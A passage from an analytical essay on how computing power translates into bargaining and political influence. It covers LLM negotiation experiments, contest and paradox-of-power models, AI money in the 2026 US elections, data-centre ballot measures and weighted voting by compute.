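North could also run a machine that always insists, since a large computer can imitate a small one. But North would have to persuade South that it would keep its promise to insist even when yielding is worth a million dollars a month more. More compute does not make such a promise more believable, so North would have to bind itself visibly before South does, perhaps through a contract or by handing the negotiation to an agent with no authority to concede.

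South's stubbornness is also risky, because North may be just as rigid. Let *r* be the probability that North always insists. South expects 4(1 − *r*) from always insisting. If South always yields, it gets 1 whether North is rigid or adaptive, because an adaptive North will learn to insist. Always insisting is therefore better for South when *r* is below three quarters.

An adaptive player also needs time to learn how its opponent behaves. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player plays a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. If the machine has *n* states, the sequence has *n* − 1 moves, and finding it can take about 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a billion for a machine with 31 states. Faster calculation does not help, because the player can test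 a sequence only by playing it.

A party can tell whether a negotiation rewards calculation or commitment by asking whether it would want the other side to know its strategy. A player in matching pennies loses every round if its opponent knows its plan, whereas South profits from its plan in Chicken only because North knows it. Most real negotiations have elements of both. A buyer wants to hide the highest price it would pay, but wants the seller to believe it will walk away above a certain figure.

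### Haggling by AI agents

In a market where each side hides its limits, better calculation should lead to better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent then represented each person on the company's messaging system. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement.

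The researchers ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods afterward.

Some items sold in more than one run, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

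The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, without knowing which model had produced them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. People who cannot tell that they are getting worse terms have little reason to switch to a better agent, so competition may not remove the disadvantage. However, these were colleagues trading spare belongings, and a company that buys the same part every week would have more chances to compare prices.

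As in the persuasion experiments, model capability is only a proxy for compute. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating scale by using six models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest does roughly 64 times as much calculation per word as the smallest. The models haggled over real products such as cars and electronics, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from another developer.

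The choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer's model, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points. When they kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and changed the seller's model, it varied by 14.9 points. This suggests that a company with one good model, negotiating both a purchase and a sale, would do better to use it for the sale.

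In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the two sides exchanged offers on quantity and payment for up to ten rounds. In one part of the study, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini played both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the total gain from the deal (the surplus).

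| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Buyers and sellers both do better with GPT-5.2 than with the weaker model, whichever model the other side uses. If GPT-5.2 costs nothing extra, both sides therefore upgrade in equilibrium. The buyer's share is then 37.9 percent, down from 41.9 percent when both use the weaker model, because the seller has upgraded too. This resembles the race to build data centres, except that the seller comes out ahead. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer gains only 2.7 points by upgrading, which may be noise with about 240 negotiations in each pairing.

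Capability predicted the split less well when the two models came from different companies. Against the other companies' best models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 percent. Gemini-3-Pro typically claimed more than four fifths of the surplus in its first offer. Qwen3-Max tended to respond with passive offers based on its costs. Differences in training may explain these patterns, but Liang and Xu could not identify the cause.

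Better models avoided bad deals more consistently. The weakest model from each company belonged to an older generation, and in 19.2 percent of negotiations between these older models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the best models. Most of the losses came from two models that do not reason step by step before answering.

Liang and Xu also varied compute directly, by changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each reply. More reasoning led to faster agreements but did not change how the two sides divided the surplus. However, both sides were copies of GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting, so neither had an advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but the four small OpenAI models it tested, which bargained over a house,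 also faced only copies of themselves. A better test would give one of two identical agents more time to reason and see whether its share grew.

### Patience and firmness

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the largest influence on how agents split the surplus was the discount factor in each agent's prompt, which determines how much of a deal's value remains after each round of delay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10 percent of the remaining value per round, and one with a factor of 0.4 loses 60 percent. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 percent of the surplus when they had the higher discount factor and about 26 percent when the sellers did.

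When models bargained with copies of themselves, the experimental conditions explained only about 15 percent of the variation in shares, so individual deals remained hard to predict. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation and capability for 8 percent. This suggests that a party may gain more from changing its agent's instructions than from paying for a better model.

A company can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, even if it isn't the company's true one. Liang and Xu calculated what would happen to a seller whose true factor was 0.7. With seven of the nine models, the seller earned most by telling its agent 0.9. Like South in the game of Chicken, the seller gains by sending a negotiator that will hold out longer than the seller itself would want to. But when the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers if told to be less patient.

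In these experiments, each agent knew the other's discount factor, which made the commitment visible. In Project Deal, by contrast, some participants privately told their agents to bargain hard, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on prices after adjusting for those participants' higher asking prices. The experiments differ in many ways, but this result is what one would expect if firmness works mainly when the other side knows about it. Outside experiments, a seller would also have to persuade the buyer that the discount factor in the prompt was genuine.

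An agent can also give way when it does not need to. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen3 model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. They told the buyer, the seller, both or neither what mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The agents' written reasoning showed that they took in this information early and accurately. But when only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller used the information to accommodate the buyer and did not ask for enough in return.

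This failure differs from North's, because the informed seller could have traded its concessions for something it wanted, while North's best reply to a rival that will not move is to yield. Requiring agents to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much each side valued them. Against such an agent, a bold opening offer may help more than a careful analysis of its preferences. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make better use of what they infer.

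The agents in Shah and colleagues' house sales also failed to make good use of a strong position. They mostly opened at the same extreme prices even when the researchers varied each side's deadline and outside option. Human negotiators in the basic version of the task, where neither side had an advantage, usually settled near the middle of the possible range. If an agent ignores a threat, the party making it gains nothing, however much compute backs the threat.

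In Liang and Xu's main experiments, negotiations took longest when both agents were patient, averaging 3.4 rounds, compared with 2.6 when the buyer was very impatient. Liang and Xu did not study what happens when both companies choose their agents' patience strategically, but two companies that both need a quick deal could each tell their agents to hold out, and the delay would then hurt both.

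## How rivals split resources between production and the fight for influence

A chip that a company uses to fight for influence cannot serve paying customers at the same time. Each holder of compute therefore has to choose how much to commit to the fight, and a large holder may commit a smaller share than its rival does.

### Contests for a fixed prize

Suppose that North and South, the two cloud companies, compete for a contract worth *V*. North commits *x*₁ chips at a cost of *c*₁ each, and South commits *x*₂ chips at *c*₂ each. With a decisiveness (*m*) of 1, a company's chance of winning equals its share of the chips committed, so North's expected profit is

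*V* × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁

North gains by adding chips until the last one raises its expected winnings by exactly what the chip costs. In equilibrium this is true of both companies:

*V* × *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁ and *V* × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₂

Adding these equations gives a total of *V*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) chips. Dividing one by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *c*₂/*c*₁, so North wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The companies spend equal amounts of money, since *c*₁*x*₁ = *c*₂*x*₂. The one with cheaper chips wins more often only because the same money buys more of them.

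The table shows what cheaper compute does when the contract is worth $900 million.

| | Both pay $10,000 per chip | North pays $5,000, South $10,000 | Both pay $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips committed by North | 22,500 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| Chips committed by South | 22,500 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Spending by each company | $225 million | $200 million | $225 million |
| North's chance of winning | 50% | 67% | 50% |
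| North's expected profit | $225 million | $400 million | $225 million |
| South's expected profit | $225 million | $100 million | $225 million |

When chips get cheaper for everyone, the companies commit twice as many and end up no better or worse off. When they get cheaper only for North, North's profit rises by $175 million and South's falls by $125 million. In a contest like this, a company should care a great deal about a cost advantage that its rival lacks and hardly at all about a general fall in prices.

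### When the weaker side stays out

For other values of *m*, the same steps give North odds of (*c*₂/*c*₁)ᵐ. If *p* is North's chance of winning, South's expected profit is *V*(1 − *p*)(1 − *mp*), which is negative once *m* exceeds 1/*p*. South would then do better to commit nothing. If North gets chips at half price, this happens when *m* passes about 1.4. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) gives the limit for evenly matched rivals as *m* = 2. Beyond the limit, no fixed pair of commitments is stable, because if South stayed out, North would cut its commitment to almost nothing, which would give South a reason to come back.

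The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which the side that commits more always wins and both sides pay what they committed. South would never commit more than 90,000 chips, because 90,000 chips at $10,000 each cost as much as the contract is worth. Below that number, each company wants to commit slightly more than the other, so in equilibrium both choose at random. North picks a number between zero and 90,000, with every number equally likely. South stays out half the time and otherwise picks the same way North does.

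To check this, suppose South commits 30,000 chips. It beats North a third of the time, so it wins $300 million on average, which is what the chips cost. The same holds for any other number of chips, so South expects to gain nothing. North can guarantee a win by committing 90,000 chips at $5,000 each, which leaves it $450 million. Any smaller number leaves it the same amount on average. North wins three quarters of the time, and each company spends $225 million on average.

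In general, the side with the higher cost stays out with probability 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. If costs are equal, neither company stays out, and each spends $450 million on average, so their combined spending equals the full value of the contract. A large cost advantage therefore lowers total spending, because the weaker side often stays out. An outsider who saw little spending might wrongly conclude that the stronger side had little influence.

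### The paradox of power

So far the prize has been fixed, and either company could buy as many chips as it wanted. Hirshleifer (1991) studied rivals with limited resources who fight over what they themselves produce. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, treats these two cases as its basic models. Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that a new rival in a fixed-prize contest adds another claimant to the same prize, while a new rival who also produces increases the total.

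In the simplest version, side 1 has resources *R*₁ and side 2 has *R*₂. Each divides its resources between production, *E*, and fighting, *F*. Total income *I* is *E*₁ + *E*₂. Under the contest success function, side 1 gets a fraction *p* = *F*₁ᵐ/(*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ) of this income, and side 2 gets the rest.

When side 1 moves one unit from production to fighting, it loses its share *p* of that unit. It also raises its share of the whole of *I* by *mp*(1 − *p*)/*F*₁, a gain of *mp*(1 − *p*)*I*/*F*₁. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *F*₁ = *m*(1 − *p*)*I*, and the same reasoning for side 2 gives *F*₂ = *mpI*.

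The two sides must fight equally hard and get half of the income each. If either side had the larger share, the equations would require it to fight less than the other, but under the contest success function the side that fights less gets the smaller share. Each side spends *m*/(2(1 + *m*)) of their combined resources on fighting, which leaves 1/(1 + *m*) of those resources as income to share.

If two sides split 100 units 60–40 and *m* = 1, each puts 25 units into fighting. The richer side produces with its remaining 35 and the poorer with its remaining 15, for a total of 50, and each gets 25. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side catches up by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. It does so because it has less production of its own to give up and more of the other side's to win. In this example, it still ends up worse off than in peace, when it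 would have kept its 40.

The result holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to match what the richer side puts into fighting. It needs at least *m*/(2(1 + *m*)) of all resources, which is 25 percent when *m* is 1 and 40 percent when *m* is 4. With a 90–10 split, the poorer side falls short of both thresholds and puts all 10 of its units into fighting. When *m* is 1, the richer side's best reply satisfies *F*₁² + 20*F*₁ = 900, so it puts 21.6 units into fighting and gets 68 percent of the income. The table gives the outcome for several values of *m*.

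| *m* | Richer side's fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Richer side's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.9 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 59% |
| 1 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 68% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 90% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 | 93% |

At *m* = 1, the poorer side ends with more than double the 10 units it would have had in peace. At *m* = 4, it loses over half of those 10 units, and the richer side ends with a larger share than it began with. The two effects balance when *m* is about 3. Schroyen and Treich distinguish a strong form of the paradox, in which both sides finish equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. The 60–40 example at *m* = 1 fits the strong form. The 90–10 split fits the weak form when *m* is below about 3 and fits neither form when *m* is higher.

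The answer can therefore depend on the technology of the fight. Schroyen and Treich cite estimates of *m* from historical battles, about 0.70 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for the Second World War. With an initial 90–10 split, the richer side would end with 61 percent of income if *m* were 0.70 and 92 percent if it were 3.42. At the values measured in board games and video games, from about 0.3 to 1.25, the poorer side increases its share.

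People in laboratories behave roughly as the model predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested it in 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox. This is good evidence that real people respond to the incentives, but it does not show which *m* applies to companies or states, because in a laboratory the experimenter chooses the rule that turns effort into a share. Schroyen and Treich also mention a later experiment in which the intensity of conflict did not change steadily with wealth, and very large budgets can make people fight less.

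### Where the paradox fails

The division between production and fighting is quite natural for compute if we measure it in chip-hours. But the same training run may produce a model that both earns revenue and wins a race. If all production also counted as fighting, a side with 90 percent of the compute would get 90 percent of the income at *m* = 1, and the poorer side would gain nothing from being more willing to fight.

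The model also assumes that the two sides fight over everything they produce. Companies normally keep most of their revenue and fight over the rest, such as revenue from customers who have not yet chosen a supplier. Suppose that in the 60–40 example each side keeps four fifths of what it produces and they fight over the remaining fifth. Both sides still put equal amounts into the fight, but only 5 units each. Total income falls only to 90, and the richer side gets 59 percent of it instead of half, so the paradox almost disappears.

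It also weakens when the two sides' production is complementary, as it might be for a chip owner and a model developer. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) gives Hirshleifer's general formula for income, *I* = *A*(*E*₁^(1/*s*) + *E*₂^(1/*s*))^*s*, where *A* measures overall productivity. The simple version has *s* = 1, and a higher *s* means that each side's work adds more to the value of the other's. With *s* = 2, the richer side in the 60–40 example ends up with 54 percent of income.

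Wealth can also change how much people are willing to spend. Schroyen and Treich separate two effects: losing a dollar hurts a rich contestant less, but winning one also benefits them less. When contestants spend money to win a non-monetary prize, as with campaign contributions, only the first effect remains, and the richer side always spends more. If the richer side gains more wealth, it spends more and the poorer side spends less, because extra spending gains little for a contestant who is far behind. When contestants put in non-monetary effort to win money, greater wealth reduces effort.

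*The paradox of power revisited* models conflict both within and between groups, and finds that the paradox holds only within them. Less productive members of a group give up less by investing in weapons, but when groups fight each other, the more productive group can mobilise more resources. Similarly, an AI laboratory with few customers may lose little revenue by using its chips to race a domestic rival, while a country with a productive AI industry may be able to bring more resources to a race with another country.

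The paradox fails at both levels in Bakshi and Dasgupta's model in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*. Each of two communities has a rich, a middle and a poor member, who all contribute voluntarily to a good that their whole community uses. If a poorer member takes from the rich one, the rich one contributes less to that good, so the poorer member has less reason to fight inside the community. Small AI companies that depend on a large company's free models could be in this position.

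### AI money in the 2026 elections

American politics in 2026 offers a rough test, with money in place of compute. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, campaigned on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

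More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. If money were the only resource and *m* were 1, Bores would have had about a 65 percent chance of winning. He lost, which is not surprising enough to reject the model. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the position Leading the Future opposed was not defeated. We therefore could not infer how money changes policy even from a reliable estimate of how it wins seats.

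After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records and independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most they spent on a candidate in a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

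Spending on safe seats makes a committee look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI networks, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. White (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026) separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and it spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers. Even the results in competitive races do not measure the effect of money, since we don't know how many of those candidates would have won without it.

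The same problem affects the most expensive race. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took the credit. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. These results could both occur if money helps a little and voters leaned in different directions in the two years.

The total is also strangely small. Two evenly matched sides together spend *mV*/2, so if *m* were 1, spending of $79 million would imply a prize worth only $158 million. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for a single Texas tax exemption for data centres. A prize of that size would imply an *m* of about 0.05. The comparison is loose, since the super PACs were not fighting over that exemption and companies also lobby in other ways. Still, a very low *m* is one plausible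 reason for such modest spending. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Companies may also hold back because each would pay for its own political spending but share the benefits of a friendly Congress with its competitors. Or they may fear that visible support hurts their candidates. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, quotes an estimate that spending on American data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. At that average rate, $79 million is about half an hour's spending, so a shortage of money is not a good explanation.

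Money can also influence politicians without being spent. White argues that much of the committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A politician who expects to face a large fund may change position or decline to run, like South in the all-pay auction. Counts of wins and losses don't measure this influence, although a run of expensive defeats probably weakens it.

### The votes on data centres

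Local votes on data centres went even worse for the industry. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won 40 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) sees the results as a sign of anger over utility costs and pollution.

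Hirshleifer's argument could explain this. Residents who expect higher electricity bills have a strong reason to organise, while a developer can often build somewhere else and may not think one town is worth a costly campaign. But public opinion is a simpler explanation. About seven in ten Americans oppose local data centres, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, and computing capacity and money don't give anyone extra votes in a referendum. Opponents would probably have won most of these votes even if neither side had campaigned. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know what each side spent in each town, and whether the vote was closer where developers spent more.

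Forty victories are also weaker evidence than they seem. The towns were not a random sample, because a measure reaches the ballot only where citizens or local officials put it there, often because a project has caused a dispute. The campaigns were not independent of one another either. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes a movement centred on Ohio. The measures also differed widely. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) counts bans, limits on megawatts, referendums on the zoning of particular sites, and non-binding advisory questions.

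The results show that a great deal of compute and the money that comes with it are not enough to win a vote among people who dislike the project. They are much weaker evidence about decisions that voters do not make directly. Zuckerman compares AI companies to the railway owners of the late nineteenth century, when concentrated wealth became political power partly through bribery. He expects AI companies to gain influence through lobbyists, lawyers and control of how people find information, none of which depends on winning a referendum.

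Texas may soon provide a better test. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, and other Democrats who won had campaigned against the industry's tax exemption. If the exemption survives, the companies' influence over legislators will look much stronger than their influence over voters.

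## When computing power is counted as votes

In the referendums on data centres, each resident had one vote, and companies got no votes for owning chips. Other bodies, such as companies with shareholders, give members votes in proportion to what they hold. If a body allocated votes by compute, a member's influence could still be far above or below its share of the compute. Where each voter has one vote, a holder of compute may be able to create more voters.

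### Votes in proportion to compute

In a weighted voting game, each voter has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches the quota. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines the two standard power indices. A voter's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. If voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, the voter whose arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning is pivotal, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is its chance of being pivotal.

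When holders A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute, any two can pass a motion by simple majority. Each holder is critical in two of the three pairs, and none is critical when all three join, so each has a Banzhaf index of one third. Each also has a Shapley–Shubik index of one third, because the second holder to join is always pivotal and each is equally likely to be second.

If six points of compute move from C to A, the shares become 51, 35 and 14. A now wins alone, and B and C are never critical. Both indices give A all the power and B none, although B has as much compute as before.

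The value of extra compute therefore depends on how close a holder is to the quota. If B holds 35 percent and A and C divide the other 65, A has a third of the power whether it holds 16 percent of the compute or 49 percent. At exactly 50 percent, B and C can no longer pass anything without A, and A's Shapley–Shubik index rises to two thirds. Just above 50 percent, it reaches 1. A holder with 49 percent should therefore be willing to pay far more for two extra points than a holder with 30 percent. If A buys those points from C, B also loses all its power but receives no payment.

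The same thing can happen with real holdings. Suppose the five leading AI developers had votes in proportion to the compute they had in use at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimates, and decisions needed a simple majority. The last column shows the result if Anthropic had 22 percent more compute, or about 262,000 extra H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Banzhaf index | Banzhaf index if Anthropic grows |
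|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 29% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 14% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 14% | 8% |

At first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair of developers that can form a majority. The other three are interchangeable, so SpaceXAI has as much power as Anthropic even though it has about half the compute. With its extra chips, Anthropic can also form a majority with OpenAI. OpenAI's share of the compute falls slightly, but its power rises because it can now choose between two partners. Petróczy cites a similar case at the IMF, where a rule change reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power. Epoch AI's estimates are too uncertain to tell which of the two distributions is more accurate. A body that voted by compute would need to audit every member's chips, and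 a small error in the count could shift a lot of power between members.

Some holders would have no power. If three holders have 30 percent each and a fourth has 10, any two of the large holders can win together, and the fourth's support never changes the outcome. Luxembourg likewise had votes but no influence in the council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972.

### A few large holders and many small ones

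An oceanic game has a few large voters and an "ocean" of voters so small that none matters alone. *Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019) applies this model to cryptocurrency miners in systems such as proof-of-work and measures each large miner's power with the Shapley–Shubik index.

Suppose one large holder has a fraction *r* of the compute, less than half, and a motion needs half to pass. The small holders join at a steady rate, and the large holder joins at a random moment. The large holder is pivotal if the small holders who joined before it have less than half of all compute and its share brings the total to at least half. Its power is the chance of this happening, *r*/(1 − *r*), so a holder with 20 percent of the compute has 25 percent of the power, and a holder with 40 percent has 67 percent.

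A second large holder can change this considerably, as Leonardos and colleagues show with several examples.

| Compute: largest, second, small holders | Power of largest | Power of second | Power of small holders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 9, 51 | 65% | 4% | 31% |
| 30, 19, 51 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| 25, 24, 51 | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| 40, 30, 30 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 40, 40, 20 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

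In the last row, either large holder can win with the support of half the small ones. Half the time, one large holder joins before half of the small ones have joined and the other joins after, so a small holder is pivotal. If both large holders join before that point, the second is pivotal, and if both join after it, the first is. The small holders have half of the power with a fifth of the compute because two equal rivals both need them. When the split is 40, 9 and 51, the largest holder has no comparable rival and gets 65 percent of the power.

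The two indices can differ sharply in such games. Petróczy considers a holder with 20 percent of the votes, with the rest split equally among small holders. With 50 small holders, the large holder's Banzhaf index is 48 percent and its Shapley–Shubik index is about 25 percent. With 300, its Banzhaf index is 99.9 percent, while its Shapley–Shubik index hardly changes. The Banzhaf index counts every coalition equally, as if each small holder voted by tossing a coin. With 300 small holders, close to half almost always vote yes, so the large holder decides the result. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every level of support among the small holders as equally likely, so the margin among them is often too wide for the large holder to change the result.

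Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, proved that large voters' combined Shapley–Shubik power is never more than twice their combined share of the votes. They found no such limit for the Banzhaf index. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing evidence that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in similar bodies. For compute, the choice of index depends on whether small owners decide independently. If they follow the same news or supplier's advice, they will tend to vote together, and the Banzhaf index will exaggerate the largest holder's power.

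### When it pays to merge

If all compute starts in an ocean of small holders and those with 30 percent of it unite, they get 43 percent of the power. Newcomers also gain by uniting. Suppose small holders have 100 units in total and new owners bring another 20. The newcomers get 20 percent of the power if they act as one, but only 20/120, or about 17 percent, if they stay separate.

The incentive can reverse when one holder is already large. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' cases, the largest holder has 55 units, the second has 5 and the small holders have 90. If newcomers bring 20 units, the formulas give them 8.9 percent of the power as a bloc and 9.1 percent as separate owners, so they lose slightly by forming their own bloc. But if they joined the largest holder, the combined holder would have 79 percent of the power, compared with a total of 57 percent for the largest holder and the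 newcomers if the newcomers stayed separate.

Uniting can hurt small holders more when there are two large rivals. Suppose the two rivals hold 40 percent each and many small holders share the other 20 percent. The small holders together have half of the power while they are separate. If they form a single bloc, any two of the three voters can win, and the bloc has only a third of the power. However, a bloc can bargain with the large holders over its support more easily than separate owners can, so it may get more from a third of the power than they get from half. Leonardos and colleagues also warn that these measures of power ignore loyalties and practical obstacles.

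### An international project with weighted votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes votes of this kind for a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that built the first global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, would share 15 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States alone would decide them, even though the other members would hold 48 percent of the votes.

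With a higher quota, the United States would need other members' support. If the other 48 percent belonged to many small members, the Shapley–Shubik power of the United States would be (100 − *q*)/48 for any quota *q* between 52 and 100 percent.

| Quota | Power of the United States | Extra votes it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0 |
| Two thirds | 69% | 14.7% |
| 75% | 52% | 23% |
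| 85% | 31% | 33% |

The United States could block any motion at every quota in the table, an advantage that the falling index hides. The index also hides the United States' advantage at the IMF, where the country has 16.49 percent of the votes. Petróczy puts its Banzhaf index there at 23.26 percent under a 50 percent quota and at 2.90 percent, the same as Japan's, under the 85 percent quota for major decisions. Yet the United States can block any major decision alone, while Japan, with 6.14 percent of the votes, cannot. A power index that adds up to 100 percent compares members' ability to complete a coalition. It does not measure how easily the body can act, which matters most to a member that prefers the status quo.

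For major decisions, such as how the AI should behave and when to release it, Forethought would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. No motion could get enough votes without the United States. If the founders agree in random order, the United States therefore completes the group whenever it comes sixth or later, which has a probability of 4/9. Otherwise, the sixth founder to agree almost always completes it, because the motion would have enough votes by then if the remaining members joined at a similar rate. The United States would therefore have about 44 percent of the power. The other eight founders would have about 56 percent of the power with only 15 percent of the votes, while the remaining members would have almost no power with up to 33 percent of the votes.

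The requirement for founders' consent could matter even more than this suggests. Investors could buy 23 percent of the equity, but only countries would vote. If companies bought all 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote. It could reach the two-thirds threshold alone, and the founders' consent would be the only check on it.

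The original Intelsat used a simpler check. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. A later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the United States at 40 percent. Under the first agreement, members made most decisions unanimously, which the indices would not predict. The United States may have compromised to keep its allies, or they may have seen no point in voting against it.

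In the proposed project, votes would depend on equity, not compute. Equity and compute can differ widely, and votes need not match equity either. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes an AI company whose shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. An owner of 1 percent of the shares would have 91 percent of the votes if those shares carried 1,000 votes each and all the others carried one. Control of the hardware could also override the votes. Forethought would place half of the project's data centres in the United States, and would give the leaders of every founder access to switches that could shut the data centres down, in case the United States tried to take them over.

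### False identities

Where each voter has one vote, a holder of compute can gain influence by creating voters. If an identity costs *c*, a budget of *B* buys *B*/*c* votes. For example, if a consultation attracts 10,000 genuine replies and a convincing false one costs 10 cents, $1,000 buys enough to match them. If both sides do this on a large scale, the genuine votes hardly matter and the side that buys more identities wins, much as in the all-pay auction.

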